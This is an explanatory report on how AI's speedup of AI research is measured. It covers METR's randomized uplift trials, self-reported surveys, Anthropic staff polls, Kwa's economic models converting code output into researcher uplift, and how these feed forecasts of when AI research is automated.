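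METR had expected the answers about months and fractions to match, because someone who needs two months to do a month's work should produce half as much in one month. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people were giving rough impressions rather than numbers they had worked out. The three measures were moderately correlated, so people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to the others. This shows that their beliefs are somewhat consistent, but those beliefs could all still be wrong.

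METR checked the answers for contradictions, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100% or more experience with AI agents than with AI models in general. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents because their answers had many such problems. Only about a third of respondents had none. Making the filter stricter or looser had little effect on most results, but it could change the median for speed.

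METR also examined the seven people who reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two others because their descriptions didn't match what it thought agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in quantity or speed rather than value. METR didn't have enough information to judge the other two.

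METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew that developers in the first trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it wasn't. METR leans towards this explanation, but its staff may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. Differences in who chose to respond could also explain the gap. About 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, while the response rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. If enthusiasts are more likely to answer an email about AI, the other groups would report larger gains even if AI helped everyone equally.

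Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial believed at the time that AI was speeding them up by a similar amount, when it was actually slowing them down, so people can evidently remember a gain of this size that they never had. The survey's respondents could still be right, because they did different work and were judging value rather than speed.

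The first trial can also be used to roughly correct the speedups reported in the survey. Its developers believed AI had sped them up by a factor of 1.25, but the measured factor was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's median of 3 by 1.5 gives a speedup factor of 2. The corrected figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4 if we account only for the uncertainty in the trial's measured effect. This is one reason to think that the real gain is smaller than the reported threefold gain, but people with other jobs and newer tools may misjudge AI's help by a different amount.

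### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has published similar estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested each new model. The estimates come from people who build AI, so they bear more directly on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

For Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. *wunan's shortform* relays a comment by Hjalmar Wijk, who suspects these figures are inflated. For Opus 4.6, 16 respondents reported productivity gains of between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. One extreme answer can greatly affect the mean of only 16 answers. If only one person answered 700%, excluding that answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

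For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 staff on Slack and reported an average gain of about four times. This doesn't establish that the gain doubled since Opus 4.6, because different people answered and the fourfold figure is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of people's answers, while the earlier twofold figures are medians. A larger poll reduces the influence of any one person, but it doesn't help if most staff misjudge their gains in the same direction.

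Anthropic also used the 16-person survey to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. Anthropic asked respondents whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, but concludes that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR based its own judgment partly on its tests of the model.

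Its most serious criticism of the survey's design is that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Even if all 16 people had chosen that option, Anthropic couldn't have concluded that the chance was small.

Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can also bias a survey, because those people may feel pressure to change their minds. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong here, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

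The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommends more neutral wording, more respondents, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or a blank where respondents can enter any percentage.

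These problems would make AI look less capable, while overestimating one's own speedup makes it look more useful. The same employees could therefore overstate how much AI helps them and understate how close it is to replacing them, so it would be wrong to correct every answer in a staff survey in the same direction.

METR suggests that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they prioritize surveying managers or people who study productivity over asking individual staff about themselves. Managers see what their teams produce and may have a less biased view of each person's gain. But like their staff, they can't observe what the team would have done without AI.

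### What each method can tell us

| Method | What it identifies | Main bias | Does it say anything about individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial that randomizes tasks | Average effect of access to AI on the tasks people submit | Some people and tasks are missing | Only if each person does many tasks |
| Trial that randomizes people | Average effect of access among those who agree to take part | People refuse or drop out | No |
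| Trial among non-adopters | Effect of offering them the tool | Enthusiasts are missing | No |
| Fixed task, with or without AI | Average effect on that task | The task may be unlike real work | No |
| Fixed task, old or new model | Gain from the newer model on that task | The task may be unlike real work, and there is no comparison with no AI | No |
| Agent transcripts | Rough upper bound on time saved on AI-assisted tasks | People wouldn't have done all the same work without AI | Yes, a rough upper bound |
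| Survey | What people believe about their gains | People misjudge their gains, and enthusiasts may be more likely to respond | Yes, but only that person's belief |
| Evaluation of AI alone | Which tasks agents complete without help | Passing a test can be easier than doing useful work | No |

Transcripts and surveys, the two methods that estimate a speedup for each person, both replace the missing no-AI time with a guess. Such guesses could still help a trial measure AI's effect on one person with fewer tasks. Before a coin flip decides whether the developer may use AI on a task, a judge could estimate from the task's description how long it would take without AI. Analysts could then adjust for both this estimate and the developer's own forecast. This would work if the two together predicted task times much better than the forecast alone.

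Someone would still have to work without AI, and METR's survey suggests how much they would need to be paid. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. If that answer is accurate, someone who earns $10,000 a month would need about $2,900 to go without them. METR considers these answers weak evidence, partly because employers get much of the benefit of AI at work. Employers might therefore want compensation too.

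METR suggests asking the question again and actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month. People would have more reason to answer carefully if they might lose access. Some respondents valued a month's access at more than their estimated pay, so the people who value AI most would be the most expensive to study. But researchers would know everyone's price, including the prices they couldn't afford. If they also timed the tasks of people who took the money, they could check whether AI saves more time for those with higher prices. If it does, that would be evidence that the people missing from the trial gain more than those in it, and would give a rough estimate of how much more.

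## Does faster coding mean faster research?

Most of the measurements so far concern programming, which is only part of a researcher's job. If half of someone's work goes ten times as fast and the other half doesn't change, 40 hours of work now takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours, an overall speedup factor of about 1.8. Averaging the factors for the two halves, 10 and 1, would give 5.5, which is far too high. Even if AI did the faster half instantly, the overall factor would be 2.

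Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports running into it when its staff began to produce more code and the people who review that code became a new bottleneck.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The factor of 1.8 applies only if the person keeps doing the same set of tasks. Someone who can code ten times as fast will probably do more coding. If they still spend 20 hours a week on it, they produce ten times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Without AI, that week's work would take 200 + 20 = 220 hours, or 5.5 times as long as the 40 hours it takes with AI. Both factors are correct, but 5.5 weights each kind of work by the time it takes with AI, while 1.8 weights it by the time it took before.

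The increase in value usually lies between these numbers. METR gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and code changes, and whose output is worth the square root of the number of documents times the number of changes. This engineer does best by splitting the day equally between the two, however fast the coding gets. METR works through speedups of 2 and 5, and the same method gives the other rows:

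| Speedup on half the work | Speedup on the old tasks | Increase in value | Speedup on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 2.83 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |

Which tasks a researcher times hardly matters when the speedup is 2, but when it is 10, one choice of tasks gives an answer three times as large as the other. METR thinks the tasks in its own trials fell between the two lists, which makes the trials' results harder to convert into value.

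The gap between speedup and added value is widest for what METR calls *Cadillac tasks*, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose someone spends 39 hours a week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and one hour having an agent build an app that would take 200 hours by hand. The speedup across the whole week's tasks is (39 + 200) ÷ 40, or about 6. If the app is worth as much as two hours of ordinary work, the value of the week's work rises by 2.5%.

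Cunningham and Whitfill show that the overstatement can be arbitrarily large. One of them started making personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had already reduced the work of building an app, but not enough to make it worthwhile, which suggests that the apps had little value.

Some tasks that nobody would have done by hand are still valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The value of the fixes depends on how much harm those errors were doing, which the four-year estimate doesn't measure.

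Using old time shares as weights doesn't solve the problem if the speedups come from new tasks. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by roughly 17%. They combined an 80% time saving with the 11% of work, weighted by wages, where people regularly use Claude. METR objects that the 80% comes from the requests people chose to give Claude. A translator might save that much time on the paragraphs they paste into a chatbot and much less on the rest of their translating, so METR thinks 17% is probably too high.

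### From one person to a laboratory

Averages over people can mislead in a similar way. Suppose AI makes nine of a laboratory's ten researchers 1.2 times as productive and the tenth 10 times as productive. The median gain is 20%. But if all ten did equally valuable work before, and their contributions simply add up, the laboratory now produces 2.1 times as much. Its output would be 5.6 times as high if the tenth researcher used to produce half of the value, and 1.3 times as high if they used to produce 1% of it.

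In general, when contributions add up:

laboratory's gain = average individual gain + covariance of gain and importance

Importance here is the value of a person's work before AI, divided by the average for the laboratory. The covariance is positive if AI helps the most important people most. METR's trials can't estimate this covariance because they record how long tasks took but not how valuable they were.

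The trials also average logarithms, which gives little weight to a few extreme gains. If individual speedups follow a bell curve on the log scale, the mean speedup is e^(τ²/2) times the median, where τ is the spread between developers on that scale. The mean is only 2% higher than the median if τ is 0.2, the value assumed in earlier examples, but 65% higher if τ is 1. A τ of 1 seems unlikely for the developers METR timed. It is more plausible in a laboratory where some people run many agents at once, but those people are the least likely to join a trial that forbids AI half the time.

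However, contributions often don't add up. If the tenth researcher's code has to wait for a slower colleague to check it, the laboratory gains less than these sums.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain from AI at Anthropic using the company's output, a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

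Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure is also a mean (total code divided by the number of contributors), so the median contributor's increase could be quite different.

Kwa wanted to know what the figure implies about *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's total useful output. The simplest version of the model uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on more than one input:

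research output = (code)^c × (other work)^(1 − c)

Here c is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With this formula, the best plan is to keep spending that share on coding however fast it becomes. If AI doesn't speed up anything else, the amount of other work therefore stays the same. Multiplying code by M then multiplies research output by M^c. With M = 8 and c = 0.5:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

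The uplift depends heavily on c. It would be exactly 2 if coding took up a third of researchers' time, and 4 if it took up two thirds. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary c.

### Why the answer barely depends on the elasticity

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes a particular answer to the question of how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking or reading results. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written η here. Kwa compares inputs with a low elasticity to left and right shoes, and inputs with a high elasticity to butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case where η = 1. A more general function, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows other values:

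U = [c × g^(η − 1) + (1 − c)]^(1/(η − 1))

U is researcher uplift and g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic can observe g, but the model links it to the increase in code:

M = g^η ÷ U^(η − 1)

For any assumed η, there is one pair of values for g and U that fits an eightfold increase. With c = 0.5, Kwa finds:

| Elasticity (η) | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
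|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When the elasticity is low, researchers who can code faster shift time to other work, which has become the bottleneck. They would produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding had become enormously more productive. When the elasticity is high, they shift time to coding, and a speedup of less than 5x is enough to produce that much code. The benefit to research is about the same in both cases because the larger speedup is harder to exploit.

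That is a coincidence of the number 8. For elasticities near 1, raising η by one unit changes the logarithm of U by about:

c(1 − c) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or when M is about 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so the uplift changes by about 2% per unit of elasticity. The elasticity matters more when M is further from 7.4. If code output had tripled, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 would lower the estimated uplift from 1.9 to 1.6. If code output had risen twentyfold, the same change would raise the estimate from 3.4 to 6.0. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

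The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays constant even as code becomes many times faster to write. Cunningham (2025), who gives the same formula for the total gain from a partial speedup, warns that this assumption is riskier when time savings are large. It would be better to trace how much time people spend on a task as it gets faster. The extra code that researchers write might go from very useful to almost worthless as they write more of it, and no single elasticity captures that well.

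Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to argue that the elasticity can't be very low. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would shift their time to keep the two in balance, and code output could at most double. An elasticity below 0.5 would require a coding speedup of more than 23x and staff who spend less than 17% of their time coding, which Kwa finds hard to believe.

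But this argument relies on researchers dividing their time in the way that produces the most research. Someone confident that code is useless without a matching amount of thought could accept the same data and conclude that Anthropic's staff write too much code.

### When AI speeds up the less important code more

AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, such as a quick script to plot data. Counting lines gives a line of that script the same weight as a line of the code that controls an expensive training run, so Kwa's next version of the model separates the two kinds of code. It assumes that they are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and that AI's speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of its speedup on low-stakes code. If AI makes writing low-stakes code 8 times as fast, it makes writing high-stakes code twice as fast.

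| Share of coding time on low-stakes code before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

In the middle row, eight times as many lines are worth only about 6.2 times as much, and the square root of 6.2 is 2.49. Kwa rules out shares below 30% because they would require even larger speedups on low-stakes code, and shares above 90% because AI researchers spend too much time on large experiments and code review. That leaves a range of 2.33 to 2.66.

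This version is slightly inconsistent. It assumes that researchers divided their coding time optimally before AI, but under the formula Kwa uses for the value of code, the assumed division is optimal only in the 50% row. Correcting this gives a range of about 2.4 to 2.8, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The range is also less robust than the earlier estimate. Under Kwa's formulas, changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 raises the uplift in the top row from 2.33 to about 2.9 and lowers it in the bottom row from 2.66 to about 1.9.

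### Is the extra code worth as much as the old code?

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably more than double the output of Anthropic's researchers, and gives 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. The most serious objections are about what the eightfold figure counts.

AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. For the ten developers in METR's first trial whose tasks allow a comparison, finished changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI as without it (a 95% interval). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83, a rough central value, leaves an increase of about 4.4 times. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

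Kwa replies that wordiness probably inflates the count by no more than a factor of about 2, because of when the increase happened. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. Within two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. This is a good argument about the later increase, but Kwa points out that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers will no longer have time to read the code, which could make it more bloated.

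Much of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. Kwa replies that the CES model already makes each additional piece of code less valuable than the last, and that such code still has some minimum value. If someone spends an hour using AI on a task that would have taken 25 hours by hand, and thinks the result justifies that hour, then each of those 25 hours of hand-coding is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of their ordinary work.

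That floor is too low to help much. If five of every eight lines were worth 4% as much as ordinary code, an eightfold increase in lines would be worth the same as a 3.2-fold increase in ordinary code, and the simple model would give an uplift of 1.8.

Researchers may not divide their time sensibly, either. Coding with AI can be fun, and developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Kwa accepts that this could lead people to code too much, and that the problem probably grows as AI gets faster. But Kwa expects it to be a secondary influence on how much code people write. Kwa also attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because METR couldn't establish whether inexperience mattered.

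Kwa considers two other objections unlikely. The first is that AI might greatly speed up low-stakes code and do nothing for the rest, but then people would presumably still write the important code by hand, and few do. The second is that the number of contributors might have changed in a misleading way, for instance if people who rarely write code had stopped and dropped out of the average. Kwa sees no sign of this, and if salespeople had started coding, they would probably have lowered the average.

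Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush finds a doubling of researchers' output plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. Kwa replies that the uplift would be below 2 times only if at least one of these problems had a very large effect and AI helped little with other work.

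Rush has the better of this exchange. Neither of his corrections is very large, and together they divide the increase by three. The table applies the simple model to different counts of useful code:

| Increase in useful code | Uplift if coding was 1/3 of the work | If it was 1/2 | If it was 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no correction) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4.4 (wordiness of 1.83) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
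| 2.7 (Rush's two corrections) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

These numbers would be higher if AI also sped up work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.83 would become 3.22, and the 1.6 in the middle of the bottom row would become about 1.9. So a doubling is plausible, but an uplift of 1.5 fits the same code count almost as well. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time now and how they divided it before AI, and by having someone measure how much of a sample of AI-written code could be deleted without losing anything.

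### From researchers to research

Even if every researcher at a laboratory became 2.8 times as productive, research would probably speed up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power and the researchers would still be sharing the same chips.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt for this step:

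research acceleration = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

The exponents sum to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. With no extra computing power, an uplift of 2.83 gives a research acceleration of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8. Reaching 2 would take an uplift of about 3.5.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and he also considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. An uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of 1.4 with an exponent of 0.3, and by 2.1 with 0.7. Doubling the pace of research would require an uplift of about 10 with an exponent of 0.3, and about 2.7 with 0.7.

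This step explains how Kwa's estimate can be compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that the boost AI gave its overall progress was "well short" of a sustained doubling. Kwa's figure of 2.83 is for researchers, and overall progress also depends on computing power. Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so making research 1.8 times as fast makes AI progress as a whole about 1.5 times as fast.

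Each step shrinks the number, from 8 to 2.8 to 1.8 to 1.5, and also shrinks the effect of errors in the code count. If only half of Anthropic's extra code is real, the estimated research acceleration falls from 1.8 to 1.5. For the same reason, code output is an insensitive measure of research pace. It would have to rise about twelvefold before the formulas implied that the pace had doubled.

Greenblatt uses *serial* uplift in the formula. A twofold serial uplift means that AI is as useful as having everyone work twice as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which is much more useful than having twice as many employees. Greenblatt notes that AI could do 90% of the work and still be worth far less than a tenfold serial speedup, so the share of research that Anthropic reports AI performing can't be used directly in the formula.

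In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed with low confidence that the serial uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55. That is well below Kwa's 2.5, though Kwa used data from a later quarter. An uplift of 1.55 would make research about 1.3 times as fast.

### Can AI help with the rest of research?

Kwa's main estimates assume that AI speeds up only coding. The best evidence on another part of research comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results.

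Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing which documents to train a language model on. To separate judgement from programming skill, they divided the work between two roles. A "Researcher", either a model or a person, described each experiment in words. A "Coder", always the same AI agent, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. The Researcher then chose the next experiment, and they repeated this until the Researcher had used 40 hours on a single high-end chip or 120 hours had passed.

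The standard for each problem was the best attempt among 24 recruited human experts. The speedup is the computing time that the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. Since December 2025, this ratio has doubled about every three months for the leading models.

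The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's score, has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months since 2023 with no sign of speeding up. A small advantage in the result can correspond to a large saving in time, as in METR's fixed-task pilot, so the ratio of 2.3 doesn't mean the model's solutions were 2.3 times as good.

The models also did well without being very original. An AI judge classified 540 of their official solutions and found no truly new components in them or in the experts' solutions. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts measured early how much results varied between identical runs, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

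Every problem came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the ratio for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance. The benchmark also does not cover choosing which problems to work on.

Uplift compares an expert who has AI with the same expert without it, and none of these results measures that. Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model with an expert, and they barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. An expert who adopted every suggestion from Opus 5.5 might match its ratio of 2.3, one who also caught its statistical mistakes might beat it, and one who overruled its best ideas might gain nothing.

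The ratio also measures computing time rather than the researcher's time, so it belongs in the computing-power term of Greenblatt's formula. If AI chose every experiment at a laboratory, and the ratio of 2.3 held there, the effect would be like having 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. Research would go about 1.5 times as fast (2.3^0.45), on top of any gain from faster coding. Both conditions are doubtful, since laboratories run many experiments at once on far more than one chip.

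In a similar comparison, Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions where one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher did 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model like this could help researchers a lot if they could tell when they were about to make a mistake. If they consulted it at random and always took its advice, they would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

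Jaffe and Sherburn could measure uplift by using the same problems and Coder but letting a randomly chosen half of the experts consult a model when they design experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time, and attempts with a human expert cost about $9,100 on average, so 100 attempts would cost roughly $900,000.

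## What can forecasts of automated AI research take from these trials?

Forecasters who try to predict when AI will automate AI research need to know how much it speeds up that research now. A randomized trial looks like the natural place to find out. But METR's trials timed open-source developers on their own projects, and a forecaster has to take four more steps to get from there to a date:

- From open-source maintainers to laboratory researchers. Researchers at an AI company design and run experiments as well as write code, and they can use models that the company hasn't released.
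- From old models to current ones. Developers in the first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and several generations of models have appeared since.
- From the average to a new person. Someone who wasn't in the trial may gain more or less than the people who were.
- From today's gain to full automation. A trial measures AI's help at one time, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast that help is growing and how much of it would amount to full automation.

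Each step adds uncertainty that the trial's own interval leaves out.

### The interval for a new developer

The step from the average to a new person is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a developer much like the 16 in METR's first trial wants to know how AI would have affected their own work in early 2025. The best guess is the trial's average, +19%, but it can be wrong for two reasons. The trial may have misjudged the average, and this developer may differ from it. If these errors are independent, their variances add:

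standard error for a new developer = √(τ² + (standard error of the average)²)

With a spread between developers (τ) of 0.2, the standard error of the average is about 0.09, so the standard error for predicting a new developer's effect is √(0.04 + 0.009) ≈ 0.22. The 95% range for that developer, called a *prediction interval*, is 0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.22 on the log scale, or −23% to +83%.

| Assumed τ | 95% interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new developer |
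|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2% to +39% | +2% to +39% |
| 0.1 | +1% to +40% | −8% to +54% |
| 0.2 | −1% to +43% | −23% to +83% |
| 0.4 | −7% to +53% | −48% to +171% |

If τ is 0.2, the chance that AI would have made this developer faster is more than one in five, even though it slowed the group down. A bigger trial would hardly narrow the prediction interval, which would still run from −20% to +76% with an unlimited number of developers.

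Forecasters usually care about how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory, where differences between individuals partly cancel out. But the speedup can also differ between laboratories and open-source projects, and from one laboratory to another, and no trial has measured how much.

### How far should one trial move a forecaster?

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI gives a laboratory's researchers no speedup or a speedup factor of 1.5. They then read that the 47 new developers in METR's second trial had a factor of 1.04. By Bayes' rule, they should multiply their odds by how much better one possibility predicts this result than the other. If errors follow a bell curve, the logarithm of that multiplier, in favour of no speedup, is:

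d × (d/2 − x) ÷ V

Here d is the log of 1.5 (about 0.41), x is the log of the measured factor (about 0.04), and V is the variance of everything that could make the trial's result differ from the laboratory's true factor. A result halfway between the two possibilities wouldn't change the odds.

If sampling error were the only thing that could go wrong, V would be about 0.004, and the odds against a factor of 1.5 would be about 12 million to one. That is absurd, because it treats open-source developers and laboratory researchers as the same people with the same tools. The forecaster should add a *transfer error* for the difference between the two settings. A value of 0.4 on the log scale seems reasonable, since the effect for returning developers in the second trial differed from the first trial's average by 0.37. The table shows the probability the forecaster should then give to the factor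 of 1.5, starting from 50%:

| Transfer error (log scale) | After the first trial alone | After the second trial alone (new developers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 47% |

So the second trial should move this forecaster from 50% to about 40%, which isn't much for more than 800 tasks.

Even the direction depends on the table's assumption that the laboratory's speedup is equally likely to be above or below the trial's. A higher speedup may be more likely, because developers held back tasks where they expected AI to help and laboratories now have better models. If the forecaster expects the laboratory's factor to be 1.25 times the trial's, the 40% becomes 54%.

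The trial is more useful as evidence against claims of large speedups. If the only possibilities were no speedup and a threefold speedup, a transfer error of 0.4 would leave about a 3% probability for the threefold speedup. This estimate doesn't adjust for missing tasks or newer models.

### What timeline models do with present uplift

Models of AI progress use today's uplift as a starting point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, has only eight parameters. One of them is f, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate. Kwa assumes that people work only on the remaining tasks and that AI never holds them up, so:

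uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

In January 2026, Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5, which means an uplift of 1.33 to 2. He describes his inputs as educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around, and lists uplift trials as one way to improve his estimate of f.

In the model, f rises along an S-shaped curve as *effective compute* grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Automation frees people to work on the remaining tasks. This speeds up research, which makes algorithms more efficient and raises f again. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

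A rough calculation shows how much the starting uplift matters. Kwa assumes that algorithms were becoming 5 times as efficient per year in January 2026 and that computing power was growing 2.6 times per year. Effective compute was therefore growing 13 times per year. If that rate never changed:

years to 99% automation = [ln 99 − ln(f ÷ (1 − f))] × k ÷ ln 13

Here k measures how slowly automation responds to better AI. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes e^k times as much effective compute, and Kwa considers values of k from 1.5 to 4.2.

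| Uplift in January 2026 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.85 | k = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 2 | 2.7 years | 5.1 years | 7.5 years |

Changing the uplift from one end of Kwa's range to the other moves the date by about a year in the middle column, while changing k moves it by five or six years. The starting uplift also has only a modest effect in Kwa's own sensitivity analysis. The dates depend most on k and on how quickly further improvements to algorithms become harder to find.

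The trials' results are hard to use in this formula. An uplift of 1.04 would mean that AI could automate only 4% of the work, which would raise the middle column's figure to 8.7 years. The first trial's factor of 0.84 can't be used at all, because it would make f negative, and the model doesn't allow for AI slowing people down.

Kwa suggests that several uplift studies over time could help estimate k. Two trials a year apart would be more useful for this model than one very precise trial, if both measured the same thing. METR's two trials did not measure the same thing, because the developers, the pay and the submitted tasks all changed.

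### The AI Futures Model

Kwa's model is a simplified version of one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The group's model includes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group originally dated this milestone using the length of programming tasks that AI agents can complete. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 (so 0.5 for an uplift of 1.5) doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift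 of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

The dates for other starting points, with Kokotajlo's other two estimates unchanged, are:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | October 2028 |
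| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Halving the gain delays the date by only one doubling time, so a large disagreement about uplift may matter little. Near an uplift of 1, though, even a small difference can move the date substantially. An uplift of 1.04 gives a date a year later than an uplift of 1.2. The second trial's interval for new developers runs from 0.92 to 1.18, and any value of 1 or below gives no date because there is no gain to double.

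Kokotajlo avoids this problem by treating 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought its estimates were too low. His figure of 2 comes mainly from other evidence, including the average of 4 in the Anthropic staff poll and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labour.

The doubling time matters at least as much as the starting point. If it were ten months instead of five, the forecast would move from May 2028 to early 2030. No trial has measured it, so Lifland and colleagues used surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those figures imply that the gain doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to about 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo raised it to five, partly in deference to colleagues.

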